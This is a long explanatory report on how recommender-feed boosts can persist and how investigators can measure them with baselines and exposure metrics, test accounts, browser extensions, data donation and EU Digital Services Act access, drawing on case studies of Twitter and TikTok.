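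The campaign may have worked for a few people. Among those who had not used the app at night in the week before, night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group, but this was only marginally significant.

Because the boost was randomly assigned, it very likely caused the lasting rise in night use. The experiment gives weaker evidence about how it did so. Retraining is the best single explanation because it accounts for both the persistence and the new mix, but a change in habits could have contributed. The campaign aimed to reduce use, so the experiment shows that a learning loop can prolong a boost's effect even when that effect is the opposite of what the sponsor wanted.

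### When tastes follow the feed

The 2019 DeepMind model of drifting interests treated each item separately. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) connected items through shared features, so liking one crime drama raises a user's predicted interest in others. This is closer to how many real recommenders work.

In their model, the system scores each item, converts the score into a predicted chance that the user will like the item, and tends to show items with higher scores. Seeing an item strengthens whatever leaning the user already had, so the user's actual chance of liking it is a little higher than predicted if the score is positive and a little lower if the score is negative. The difference is small when the user already has a firm opinion of the item.

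For example, a score of 0.5 gives a predicted 62% chance of a like, but for a user of moderate sensitivity the actual chance is 79%. The system receives more likes than it predicted and raises the score. The user's liking has also risen, however, so the prediction is still too low and each correction leads to another.

Kalimeris and colleagues proved that if the items are varied enough, this process has only one resting point, a user with no preferences. That point is unstable, since any slight preference grows with every step. They also simulated users who leaned toward a rare kind of content, which could stand for problematic videos. The system showed these users more and more of it, even when it made up only 0.1% of the catalogue. Ordinary items with similar features led the system toward the rare ones.

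These results depend heavily on the assumption that taste always runs slightly ahead of the prediction. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) cites evidence that people also tire quickly of very similar recommendations. This creates a loop in the opposite direction, where more exposure reduces interest, so a boost to a category that people soon tire of would tend to undo itself.

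The 2021 paper also reports a three-week field test at Facebook. The researchers selected users who had seen probable borderline nudity in more than a quarter of their videos, on average, over a week. They multiplied the scores of such videos by 0.1 for a treatment group of 37,000 people and left the scores unchanged for a control group of the same size. The treatment group saw progressively less of this content, and its likes, comments and other interactions rose by up to 2%.

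This is field evidence about demotion, but it doesn't show whether people's tastes changed, because lower scores would reduce exposure either way. To find out, the researchers would have had to restore the normal scores and see whether people still chose fewer of the videos.

### Two simulated years of retraining

*The Diversity Paradox revisited* tested what happens when a recommender retrains every month for two years. It started with real records of purchases by 1,021 Amazon customers and of listening by 366 users of the music service Last.fm, then simulated what these people would choose next under eight recommenders. In each simulation, users took a fixed proportion of their choices from the recommendations and made the rest on their own. That proportion ranged from none to all across the simulations.

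At the end of the two years, simulated users who relied more on recommendations generally made more varied choices than those who relied on them less, most clearly in music. But that comparison doesn't show how each user changed. When the researchers followed the same users through time, each user's choices became steadily less varied, however much they relied on recommendations.

The recommender was not the only cause, because variety also fell among simulated users who ignored it completely. Past favourites made up 40% of the items these users considered, and items popular with everyone made up another 40%, so some narrowing was built into their behaviour. The finding is a good reason to measure feeds over time, but it does not show how much a real recommender narrows them.

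The effect on total demand depended on the recommender and the market. With one system, SpectralCF, the concentration of Amazon purchases rose from 0.71 when nobody used the recommendations to 0.95 when everybody did, on a scale where 0 means all items sell equally and 1 means one item gets every sale. SpectralCF had a much smaller effect on Last.fm, where the top music gained plays mostly from people who already listened to it. Another system, ItemKNN, increased attention to niche items in both markets.

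How long a boost can last depends partly on the retraining schedule. In the second simulated year, the systems trained on the latest twelve months of data plus a fixed set from the start. Under that schedule, clicks from a one-week promotion would stay in the training data for a year. Those clicks could also influence later choices, and the data from those choices would stay even longer. A shorter window would drop the promotion's clicks sooner, but it would also discard useful evidence about people's long-term interests.

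### Creators respond to what the ranking rewards

A boost can also change the supply of content to recommend. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people who post learn from the ranking what spreads, which gradually changes the information available to everyone. This would affect even users who never saw a boosted post. It would also be hard to detect by comparing two groups of users, because both groups draw on the same supply. Clementson's article is a commentary and does not measure the effect.

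Creators report changing their work to suit the ranking. *Reply, Delete, or Ignore?* (Shim and Jhaver, 2026) describes earlier studies in which some creators thought that algorithms favoured provocative content and adjusted what they made. Others asked viewers for comments because they believed that higher counts would bring wider promotion. In Shim and Jhaver's own earlier research, some creators thought that even toxic comments might help.

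These beliefs can be wrong. For example, X's formula ignores the likes a post already has. A mistaken belief can still affect supply. A creator who does not know that a boost has ended has no reason to stop making what it favoured.

Habit may have a similar effect on ordinary users. Ceylan and Wood (2026) argue in *From Likes to Trusts*, a review of misinformation research, that people learn from likes to share attention-grabbing content, and that sharing it can become habitual even when it is inaccurate. If so, people might keep sharing such content for a while after the ranking stops rewarding it.

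Much of the other work on creators is theoretical. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (2026) considers an algorithm that shows each viewer only their favourite category, regardless of quality. Creators then have no reason to make an effort, and quality collapses. If the algorithm shows only items above a minimum quality, creators can gain from better work. Some viewers receive videos that are not worth their time, but their attention gives creators a reason to make improvements that other viewers value more. By this report's definition, such a feed serves an external objective for the viewers who lose out, even though it is meant to benefit other users.

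How fast the system learns also affects creators. Hu, Jagadeesan and colleagues (2026), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Content in Online Recommender Systems*, modelled creators who compete for recommendations and care more about rewards now than later. The platform uses a standard learning algorithm that favours creators whose past work was good. If the cost of a video is the square of the effort put into it, they proved that

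effort ≤ η(1 − γ)β / (1 − β)

Here η (eta) is the learning rate, or how strongly past quality affects the next recommendation, γ (gamma) is the share of recommendations made at random, and β (beta) is how much a creator values a reward next period compared with the same reward now. An effort of 1 costs as much as one recommendation earns. If β is 0.9 and γ is 0.1, effort is at most 0.81 when η is 0.1 and at most 0.081 when η is 0.01.

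Standard versions of the algorithm lower the learning rate over time, or set it very low from the start for long runs. Good work then affects future recommendations so little that it is no longer worthwhile for creators, and their effort approaches zero. The model does not include promotions, but its logic suggests that a creator who built a strong record during a boost could rely on it for some time. Hu and colleagues found that, in theory, permanently dropping any creator whose work falls below a set quality can keep effort up. They do not expect real platforms to use these exact algorithms, and their model assumes that creators plan all their work at the start.

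In *User-Creator Feature Polarization in Recommender Systems with Dual Influence*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2024) modeled tastes and content changing together. Users move toward content they like and away from content they dislike, while creators move toward users who like their work and away from those who don't. They proved that if every creator has some chance of reaching every user, and neither side changes too fast, nearly all starting points eventually lead to either a single cluster of similar users and creators or two opposite clusters.

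Showing everyone a few random items therefore does not prevent polarization in this model, although such exploration is a common remedy when the content is fixed. Showing each user only the few most relevant creators can prevent polarization. With 50 creators and five available to each user, ten separate clusters can last indefinitely.

Once the users and creators in this model have formed one or two clusters, they stay in them, so a temporary boost that pushed them into that state would have a permanent effect. Lin and colleagues did not work out how quickly polarization happens, so on a real platform it could take weeks or far longer than any platform lasts.

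## Choosing a baseline and a measure of exposure

An investigator needs a baseline, which is an estimate of what a feed would otherwise have looked like, to show that a boost shifted the feed or that the shift outlasted the boost. If promoted videos fill 20% of a feed, that may be more than a chronological feed would contain but less than the same feed contained last month. *Making Amplification Measurable* (Stray, Thorburn and Bengani, 2023) argues that no baseline is correct or neutral for every purpose, so it is better to use several.

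| Baseline | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Chronological feed | How does the ranked feed differ from the latest posts by accounts the user follows? |
| Same ranker without the boost | What does this particular boost change? |
| Pool of eligible items | Does the system show a category more often than a random choice among the available items would? |
| Ranking by stated preference | How far is the feed from what users say they want? |
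| Period before a change | What is different now? |

The second comparison isolates the effect of an external objective, but only if someone already suspects that objective. The other comparisons mix this effect with the effects of ordinary personalisation.

### How each baseline can mislead

Outsiders can often collect a chronological feed, because X and some other platforms let users switch to one, but this feed favours accounts that post a lot. Over a week, the exact order of posts hardly matters, and each followed account's share of the feed is roughly its share of the posts. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models the feed this way. An account that posts 40 times a day therefore gets about 20 times the exposure of one that posts twice a day. Against this baseline, a ranker that gave both accounts equal space would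 seem to suppress the first and promote the second.

A chronological baseline also takes the list of followed accounts as given. Duskin, Schafer and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew*, ran 18 test accounts around the 2022 US midterm elections. The politics of the accounts they followed predicted the slant of their feeds better than whether the feeds were ranked or chronological. About half of the test accounts had found people to follow through Twitter's suggestions, so the platform had influenced their chronological feeds too. Past boosts can also affect the baseline by winning an account extra followers, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* points out.

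Posts from accounts the user does not follow never appear in a chronological feed unless someone the user follows reposts them. Ye, Luceri and Ferrara's *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) studied X during the 2024 US election and found that such posts made up 56% to 62% of the posts shown to test accounts that followed anyone. The researchers therefore compared left-leaning and right-leaning accounts with balanced ones, which followed outlets and candidates from both sides. That comparison can detect differences in how X treats the three groups, but not a tilt that X applies equally to everyone.

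The sleep-reminder experiment by Luo and colleagues is the clearest comparison of the same ranker with and without a boost. Outsiders can only approximate such a comparison, by rebuilding the ranker. Li and Gao (2026), in *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?*, re-implemented the code that Twitter released in 2023, calibrated a simulation on posts about the 2024 election and changed only the scoring rule. Changing the weights did little to reduce the extra exposure of posts that linked to low-credibility sites, and sometimes increased it. A rule that held a post back unless it was likely to draw replies or quotes reduced that extra exposure, though only among simulated users.

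A test that removes a boost after it has run for some time can understate its effect. In the car-video model, when users like cars as much as anything else, the boost raises cars from 50% to 70% of the feed in ten rounds. In the next round, cars would make up 71.5% of the feed with the boost and 70% without it. An investigator who compared only those two figures would attribute 1.5 percentage points to the boost and miss the 20 points it had already added. The comparison would also miss a goal built into the action weights or the training label, because both versions of the ranker would share it.

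*A User-Driven Framework for Regulating and Auditing Social Media* (2023) proposes a random draw from the pool of eligible items as the default baseline. If most of the pool is spam, even an excellent feed will be far from this baseline. The result also depends on the stage at which the pool is taken. Suppose a shop's own brand makes up 10% of its catalogue, 60% of the candidates its search retrieves and 60% of what customers see. The shop shows its brand as often as a random draw from the candidates would, but six times as often as a random draw from the catalogue would.

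Ranking by stated preference requires asking people about individual items. For *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) collected the first ten tweets in the ranked timelines of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. They asked the users whether they wanted to see tweets like each one, then built a third timeline from the tweets each user valued most. This timeline could include only tweets from the first two, so if neither contained local news, a user who wanted it would get a baseline without any. Whether such answers should count for more than clicks is a separate question about welfare.

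A feed can be compared with its own past instead of with a second feed, but other things may have changed in the meantime. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) gave automated accounts an interest such as food or gaming and measured how common matching videos became. Its main baseline was each account's early period, before such videos increased sharply. That period reflects what TikTok shows new accounts, and this selection may already serve some other goal. With older accounts, the news and unrelated product changes also affect the comparison.

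Timing can also affect the other baselines. Duskin and colleagues describe an experiment during the 2020 US election in which Facebook's ranked feed contained less material from untrustworthy sources than a chronological feed. Facebook had a temporary measure in place at the time, which may explain the result.

### Four measures and a worked example

To measure exposure, Stray and colleagues recommend counting impressions, the times people saw an item, because users have little control over which posts appear, whereas clicks depend heavily on their own behaviour.

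A position-weighted exposure share allows for position bias by counting the top slots of a feed more heavily. To calculate it, add up the weights of the slots that a category fills, then divide by the total weight of all the slots:

share(c) = Σᵣ w(r) · 1[item in slot r belongs to c] / Σᵣ w(r)

Here w(r) is the weight of slot r. Suppose a feed has five slots. The first has a weight of 1, and each later slot has half the weight of the one before. A single promoted item fills 20% of the slots, but its weighted share is 52% if it is in the first slot and 3% if it is in the last.

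The weights are usually assumed. Ye and colleagues chose a curve that gives the top 20% of a feed about 70% of the attention. In a feed of 500 posts, each post then counts about 1.2% less than the one above it. They took the 70% figure from research on how views are spread across an account's videos on TikTok and YouTube, which may be a poor guide to how far people scroll on X. An operator can instead estimate the weights from its own viewing records.

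The other three measures compare each category's share under the baseline, p, with its share in the feed people received, q.

- **Amplification ratio:** the served share divided by the baseline share, or q / p. A ratio above 1 means the category gained.
- **Total variation distance:** half the sum of the absolute differences between the shares, or ½ Σ |q − p|. It is the fraction of exposure that would have to move between categories to turn one feed into the other.
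- **Kullback–Leibler divergence:** the average logarithm of the amplification ratio, weighted by the served shares, or Σ q · ln(q / p). It is 0 when the two feeds match and has no upper limit.

The table applies them to an invented feed.

| Category | Baseline share | Served share | Difference | Amplification ratio | q · ln(q / p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.30 | 0.20 | −0.10 | 0.67 | −0.0811 |
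| Friends | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 | 0.75 | −0.0863 |
| Entertainment | 0.20 | 0.30 | +0.10 | 1.50 | +0.1216 |
| Promoted | 0.10 | 0.20 | +0.10 | 2.00 | +0.1386 |

The absolute differences add up to 0.40, so the total variation distance is 0.20. The last column adds up to a divergence of about 0.093. Entertainment and promoted items both gained 0.10, but promoted items contribute more to the divergence because they started from a smaller share. The divergence also depends on which feed comes first, and swapping the two gives 0.086.

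Neither distance shows which categories gained. Suppose the system had instead served 0.40 news, 0.50 friends, 0.10 entertainment and no promoted items. The total variation distance from the baseline would still be 0.20, and the divergence would rise to 0.157, even though the promoted items had disappeared. So an investigator who suspects a particular goal should report the distance along with the ratio or difference for the category that serves that goal.

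All these figures depend on the baseline, so they can change even if users see the same feed. If a second baseline has a share of 0.15 for promoted items and 0.35 for posts from friends, with the rest as before, the promoted ratio for the original served feed drops from 2.0 to 1.33, the total variation distance to 0.15 and the divergence to 0.052.

Ratios can make small categories look more important than they are. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026) compared X's "For You" feed with its chronological "Following" feed in November 2024. The share of toxic posts was 39% higher in the ranked feed, and the share of political posts was 14% higher. But toxic posts made up only 3.9% of the chronological feed and political posts 38%, so the increases were about 1.5 and 5.4 percentage points. For daily figures on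 single accounts, the researchers used differences because many accounts saw no toxic posts in their chronological feed on a given day, and a ratio would have required dividing by zero.

The divergence also becomes infinite if the feed contains anything that the baseline lacks. Ye and colleagues avoided zeros by adding 1 to the numerator and denominator of their ratio, which compares an account's weighted appearances per 1,000 tweets. This keeps the ratio finite but understates changes for rarely seen accounts. An account that went from 0.1 to 0.2 appearances would show a rise of 9%, although its exposure had doubled.

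Chance also produces distances above zero, because a distance can't be negative and random differences therefore don't cancel out. The shares in a random sample of 100 items from the first baseline above would differ from it by a total variation distance of about 0.07 on average, and those in a sample of 1,000 by about 0.02. Real feeds vary more than this because neighbouring posts tend to be alike. A measured distance therefore needs a null check, which is a calculation of how large it would be without a real shift.

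### Twitter's chronological control group

When Twitter began ranking its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of users on the chronological version. In *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021), Huszár, Belli and colleagues, most of them Twitter staff, compared this control group with a treatment group, 4% of users, that had the ranked timeline. They counted a tweet as seen if at least half of it stayed on screen for half a second.

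Their measure of amplification used reach, the number of people who saw at least one tweet from a given set on a given day:

amplification = ((T + 1) / (4C + 4) − 1) × 100%

T is the reach in the treatment group and C is the reach in the control group. The 4 adjusts for the larger treatment group, and the added numbers keep the fraction defined when C is zero. If T is 799 and C is 99, the fraction is 800/400, which is a ratio of 2.0 and an amplification of 100%.

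The study covered 3,634 accounts of national legislators in seven countries from April to August 2020. In Canada, amplification was 43% for the Liberals and 167% for the Conservatives. In Britain, it was 112% for Labour and 176% for the Conservatives. The main party of the right had higher amplification in six countries, and there was no clear difference in Germany. Parties of the far left and far right generally had less amplification than moderate parties.

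An increase in one party's reach means little by itself, because every party can gain reach at once. Shares of a feed can't all rise, since they must add up to 1. Milli and colleagues note that Twitter's ranked timeline led people to spend more time on the platform, which would give many kinds of tweets more reach. Comparing parties is more informative. Ranking multiplied the reach of Canada's Conservatives by 2.67 and that of its Liberals by 1.43, so the Conservatives' multiplier was about 1.9 times the Liberals'. In Britain the equivalent ratio is 1.3.

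The difference between parties disappeared when Huszár and colleagues compared individual politicians in the United States, Britain and Canada. Both results can be true because audiences overlap. Suppose the control and treatment groups are the same size, and every politician reaches 100 people in the control group and 150 in the treatment group, an amplification of 50%. If a party's two politicians always reach the same people, the party's amplification is also 50%. If another party's two politicians reach the same 100 people in the control group but separate audiences of 150 in the treatment group, that party's reach grows from 100 people to 300, an amplification of 200%.

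Results also depend on how researchers define categories. When Huszár and colleagues studied links to US news outlets, they used two sets of political bias ratings. With one set, the ranked timeline amplified right-leaning partisan outlets slightly more than left-leaning ones. With the other, the clearest result was that it amplified the most left-leaning outlets less than the rest.

The experiment probably understates the effect of ranking, because users in the control group saw tweets that people with ranked timelines had reposted. They also received personalised search results and suggestions of accounts to follow. Twitter had used the experiment to improve its ranking, so the system being tested kept changing. Because users were assigned at random, the experiment is good evidence that the ranked timeline favoured the main right-wing parties in most of these countries, but not that anyone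 at Twitter intended it. The researchers suggest that parties may use the platform in different ways. A model that learned from engagement could then favour one party without anyone deliberately boosting it.

### What people choose, receive and open in a news app

An operator with full logs can also compare exposure with what users say they want and what they open. *When Exposure Is Not Attention* (Park, 2026) does this for a mobile news app, using records from January to June 2026 that cover 1,583 user profiles, 95,143 recommended articles and 17,512 clicks.

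Park could compare the news categories users had selected in their profiles with the articles they opened for 698 users. The category a user clicked most was among their selected ones in 77% of cases, compared with an average of 62% when Park shuffled the selections among users 10,000 times. Many people select the same popular categories, so much of the agreement doesn't depend on individual taste. A stricter measure compared the selected categories with each user's three most-clicked categories, dividing the number on both lists by the number on at least one. The average was 0.23, against 0.16 after shuffling.

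The link between recommendations and clicks was weak. Of the 11,440 clicks on days when the user had a recorded recommendation list, 11.3% were on articles in that list. Park's baseline was a list of the same length drawn at random from everything the app recommended to anyone that day, which would have contained 9.1% of the clicked articles. The difference of 2.2 percentage points has a 95% confidence interval of 0.6 to 4.4. A list of the articles most often recommended to other users that day would have contained 9.5%, so popularity explains little of the match.

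The records do not show whether users saw the recommendations before they clicked, or saw them at all. Most clicks came from elsewhere in the app, including 65% from headline sections. An audit of only the recommendation lists would therefore miss most of the ways people reached the news, as well as any steering in the headline sections.

Comparing samples of different sizes also made people seem to read much more narrowly than the app recommended. The largest category accounted for 37% of recommendations and 69% of clicks, but most users had far more recommendations than clicks, and a small sample tends to contain fewer categories. Park therefore repeatedly drew a random sample of each user's recommendations, equal in number to their clicks. Before this adjustment, the average gap in entropy, a measure of how evenly items are spread across categories, was 0.288 on a scale from 0 to 1. Afterwards,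 it was 0.032 among users with at least five clicks and close to zero among those with at least ten.

For the 251 users with the fullest records, clicks remained more concentrated than the matched recommendations when measured by the sum of the squared category shares, which was 0.082 higher for clicks. For the same users, Park calculated the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two distributions with their average and so stays finite when one of them lacks a category. It averaged 0.471 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.032 for the two feeds in the worked example. Some of Park's figure may be noise, since two samples of five articles from the same source can easily differ a lot.

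Even if the gap between recommendations and clicks is real, its cause is unclear. Users may prefer a narrower range of news than the app recommends, or the headline sections may have offered them a narrower range. The recommendation logs are not enough to tell which, because they do not record everything those sections displayed.

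## Gathering evidence from outside the platform

Park worked from the news app's own logs. Investigators without such logs have four main ways to get exposure data. They can run automated test accounts, ask volunteers to install a browser extension, ask volunteers to donate the data a platform holds about them, or apply for data under a law that requires platforms to provide it.

| Method | What it can show about a loop that adapts | Main cost | Typical error |
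|---|---|---|---|
| Test accounts | How the feed changes when behaviour changes in a known way | Devices, accounts and work to get past bot detection | Scripts behave unlike people |
| Browser extension | What real users receive, in order, from the day they install it | Recruiting volunteers and repairing the software when the site changes | Phone apps are missing |
| Data donation | Months or years of a real user's past activity | Guiding each volunteer through the export | Skipped items are often missing |
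| Legal access | Internal records, possibly including tests of a boost | Applications, secure storage and waiting | The operator prepares the data and may leave things out |

### Test accounts

A test account follows a script, so one might watch football videos to the end and skip everything else, while another watches cooking videos and skips football. The researcher records what each account is shown. Because the script fixes the behaviour, test accounts are the easiest way for an outsider to find out whether a recommender responds to its user at all.

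Test accounts can also show whether a recommender treats users with opposing politics alike. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race* (2025), researchers created hundreds of accounts in Texas, New York and Georgia and started each on partisan videos. The accounts watched about 394,000 videos between 30 April and 11 November 2024. Republican accounts received about 11.8% more videos aligned with their own party than Democratic accounts did, and Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more videos aligned with the opposing party. The gaps remained after the researchers controlled for engagement with the videos and channels. The researchers' later account, *Auditing TikTok's Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives*, gives the first gap as 11.5% and reports that the opposing videos sent to Democratic accounts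 were overwhelmingly attacks on Democrats.

Two accounts running the same script can still get different feeds, so an audit needs to run each script on several accounts to measure how much feeds differ by chance. Collecting more videos per account doesn't make up for having too few accounts. Suppose eight accounts collect 350 videos each, and videos in the same feed have a correlation of 0.1. For estimating an average, those 2,800 videos give only as much information as 2,800 / (1 + 349 × 0.1), or about 78, independent ones. If 80 accounts collected 35 videos each, the same total would be equivalent to about 636.

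A script also has to respond to every video in some way, and the recommender learns from each response. If the script stays longer on political videos to record them, the extra watch time is a signal to recommend more politics.

### TikTok before the Saxony-Anhalt election

The campaign group Global Witness published a small audit of this kind on 8 December 2026. It covers TikTok in the two weeks before the 6 September election in the eastern German state of Saxony-Anhalt. Wannenmacher (2026) checked the figures for the fact-checking site Mimikama in *TikTok vor der Wahl in Sachsen-Anhalt*.

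Global Witness set up eight accounts, one for each combination of age (18 or 39), gender and political leaning. To train them, the researchers let selected videos run longer and then searched for "Sachsen-Anhalt". They liked nothing and followed nobody during this stage. Each account then automatically opened 25 videos a day in the "For You" feed, or about 350 over the two weeks. If an AI model judged that a video concerned German politics or the state, the account stayed on it for 30 seconds.

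Seven of the eight accounts received more posts that Global Witness classed as right-wing than left-wing. The right-trained account for an 18-year-old man received 64 right-wing posts and 9 left-wing posts, while the left-trained account for a man of the same age received 15 and 9. The exception was the left-trained account for an 18-year-old woman, which received 3 right-wing posts and 19 left-wing posts.

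Seven of eight accounts leaning right is weaker evidence than it sounds. Four of the accounts had right-wing training, and a feed that simply followed its user would lean right for all four. That leaves the four left-trained accounts, three of which leaned right. If each had been equally likely to lean either way, three or more would have leaned right 31% of the time.

The share of posts each group received from the other side is more informative. For left-trained accounts, right-wing posts made up 43% of the classified posts at age 18 and 80% at age 39. For right-trained accounts, left-wing posts made up only 13% and 17%. This suggests that the feed followed right-wing interests more closely than left-wing ones, at least for these accounts. But the percentages don't fully match the counts for individual accounts. The two left-trained 18-year-olds received 18 right-wing posts out of 46, which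 is 39% rather than 43%, and Wannenmacher found no explanation for the mismatch. He also found that Global Witness miscalculated the ratio of 15 to 9 as 1.3 to 1, when it is about 1.7 to 1.

The categories are broad as well. Global Witness's headline refers to "far-right content", but its right-wing category includes posts from the centre-right CDU, the liberal FDP and the BSW, a party that broke away from the Left Party, along with the far-right AfD. So the published counts do not show how many posts came from the far right. The report's 68% figure is for search results for the state's name, not the feed.

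TikTok replied that eight automated accounts cannot represent its users' experience, that the search had already signalled an interest in politics, and that it does not favour any party or candidate. Global Witness answered that the accounts had searched only for the name of the state. TikTok is right that eight accounts is a small number, though an audit can compare scripted accounts without claiming that they represent users. The search matters less when comparing the accounts, because all eight made it, but it does make the audit a poor guide to how much politics an ordinary user would see.

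An untrained account would have helped by showing what TikTok recommends when it has no data on a user's politics. Global Witness came closer to this before Germany's federal election in February 2025, in an audit covered by Nieman Lab. It used new accounts on wiped devices and followed four parties and their leaders. That design measures an overall tilt better than the 2026 design, which is better suited to measuring how the feed adapts but has too few accounts, one per profile, to do it well.

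The supply of videos could also explain some of the difference. According to *AfD ist Partei mit größter Sichtbarkeit auf TikTok* (Baack, 2026), a University of Potsdam study found days before the vote that, of the state's political accounts on TikTok, the AfD lead candidate's was by far the most visible. If people post and watch more material from one side, a ranker with no political goal may recommend more of it. But visibility depends partly on the ranking, so the Potsdam finding cannot show whether the candidate's visibility led to more recommendations or resulted from them.

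Global Witness tried to address this problem in an audit before Poland's 2025 presidential election. Its accounts received five times as much content supporting the nationalist Karol Nawrocki as content supporting the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski, even though Trzaskowski's official account had 12,000 more followers and nearly a million more likes, as quoted in Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (2025). But official accounts may be a poor measure of supply. In Germany's 2025 election, ordinary users were the main source of the AfD's visibility on TikTok, according to the University of Copenhagen's *AfD dominated TikTok in the German election*.

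### Records from real users

A browser extension is a small program that volunteers add to their web browser. It can copy each post and its position as the page loads and send both to researchers. It can also ask volunteers about a post as they see it. The experiment on X that found a lasting change in the accounts people followed also used extension data.

An extension records what a recommender shows after adapting to a real person, whose history no script could reproduce. If it runs for weeks, researchers can follow changes in the feed, but they can't easily tell what caused them, because the volunteer's behaviour and the feed change together. Extensions also miss what people see in phone apps, which is a serious gap for a service like TikTok. A page may load posts that the volunteer never scrolls down to, so the extension should check which posts were on the screen. If the site changes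 its layout, the extension may stop recognising some posts, which can look like a fall in exposure.

Data donation lets researchers study phone use. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, and large platforms let users download it as a file. A volunteer requests the file, opens it in the researchers' software, removes anything private and sends the rest. The Weizenbaum Institute, a research centre in Berlin, collected TikTok data this way before the city's election in September 2026, according to its announcement *Was sehen Berliner:innen vor der Wahl auf TikTok?* (2026).

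The great advantage of donated data is that it can cover the time before anyone suspected a boost, which gives researchers a "before" period for comparison. Donated records are often less complete than those collected by an extension. A viewing history lists the videos someone played, but it may leave out those that were shown on a menu and not clicked. Researchers cannot classify a video from its link if it has since been deleted. Many people who agree to donate never finish the export.

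With both methods, the people who volunteer may differ from those who don't. Suppose political videos fill 30% of the feed for a fifth of users and 5% for everyone else, an average of 10%. If people in the first group are four times as likely to take part, they make up half of the volunteers, and the measured average is 17.5%. Recruiting more people in the same way would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't remove this bias. Comparing each volunteer's feed before and after a change reduces the problem, although the change may affect volunteers differently from other users.

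### Data access under European law

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act gives researchers two ways to get data from platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

The first covers internal data. A researcher applies to a national regulator, and the regulator in the country where the platform has its EU base decides whether to approve the request. For many of the largest platforms, that country is Ireland. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data and promise to publish their results free of charge. The data must be necessary for studying a "systemic risk" in the EU, such as a threat to elections, public health or consumer protection, or the platform's measures against one. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform has 15 days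 to ask for changes, on the grounds that it lacks the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets, but it must propose an alternative.

The detailed rules for this procedure took effect on 29 October 2025. They give examples of data that researchers might request, including data about recommendations and the results of tests of new features. So this is the only one of the four methods that could give an outsider the ranker's output with and without a particular boost. Researchers still have to know what to ask for, so the rules require platforms to publish an overview of the data they hold.

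The second way covers data already public on the platform, and non-profit groups outside universities can use it too. This data can help measure supply, for example by counting the posts each party's supporters publish. It doesn't show who received those posts, because personal feeds aren't public.

Formal rights to data have not made recommenders easy to study. In October 2025 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok and Meta had made access to public data too burdensome. That December it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. In August 2026 the social media researcher Jakob Ohme explained to Moraht (2026), in *AfD auf Tiktok*, why platform algorithms were still hard to study. Enforcement is also slow. On 6 November 2026 the Commission issued its fifth preliminary finding against TikTok, this time about the recommender itself, but the company had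 not yet faced far-reaching consequences, according to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). An investigator with an election a few weeks away would do better to start with test accounts or volunteers and apply for internal data at the same time.

Data from the platform can be wrong too. In 2021 Facebook admitted that a dataset it had given to academics left out about half of its US users because it could not classify their politics. Donated histories help check for this kind of error, since they should match the platform's data for the same people.

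### A test that needs only yes-or-no reports

Outsiders can sometimes detect promotion without a baseline feed. *Detecting Sponsored Recommendations* (Krishnasamy, Sen and colleagues, 2015) presents a test in which cooperating users report only whether each recommendation suited them. The test checks whether the same unsuitable items were recommended to many people.

Suppose 100 users receive 20 recommendations each, and 600 of the 2,000 are unsuitable. In a system that doesn't steer users, these misses are scattered across the catalogue. A second system takes 400 of its 2,000 recommendations from ten promoted items, and 360 of those (90%) miss. If 240 of its other 1,600 recommendations also miss, both systems have an average miss rate of 30%, so comparing the averages would not distinguish them.

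Krishnasamy and colleagues define the two kinds of system, which they call engines, as follows.

- **An objective engine** estimates how much each user would like each item, with random errors that are independent across users, items and rounds. Of any two items a user has not yet received, the one with the higher estimate is at least as likely to come next.
- **A biased engine** has a small set of promoted items. With probability γ (gamma) it recommends one of these, and otherwise it may use any method. It can choose the promoted item that suits the user best.

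Neither engine recommends the same item to the same person twice. "Biased" is much narrower here than "steered". For example, an operator that gave purchases more weight to earn more commission would have an external objective but no small set of promoted items.

The test then runs in rounds, with one recommendation per user in each.

1. For every item, count the users who have received it so far and found it unsuitable.
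2. In round t, add up the t largest of these counts.
3. If the total reaches a threshold, declare the engine biased and stop.
4. Otherwise go on to the next round, up to a limit of Q rounds.

The number of items grows with the rounds because the users don't know how many items the operator is promoting.

The threshold depends on how many misses an honest engine could put on a few items. If 500 items suit a user, an honest engine must give each of them at least as good a chance as any unsuitable item, apart from errors in its estimates. A particular unsuitable item therefore has at most about 1 chance in 500 of coming next. For n users and f suitable items per user, the expected number of misses on any chosen set of t items by round t is at most about

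p = Σ n · t / (f − l + 1), for l from 1 to t

With 100 users and 500 suitable items each, p is about 20 in round 10. The threshold has to be higher, because the test searches for the worst set of items in the whole catalogue, and some set will look bad by chance. When the engine's estimates are accurate, the threshold is the number x above p that satisfies

x · ln(x / p) − x + p = (t + ½) · ln m

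where m is the number of items in the catalogue. The table applies this to the two invented systems, with a catalogue of 10,000 items. It assumes that the honest system's misses fall at random and that the promoted items share their misses evenly.

| Round | Items counted | Misses on them, honest system | Misses on them, promoting system | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 6 | 45 | 41 |
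| 10 | 10 | 14 | 180 | 110 |
| 20 | 20 | 38 | 373 | 312 |

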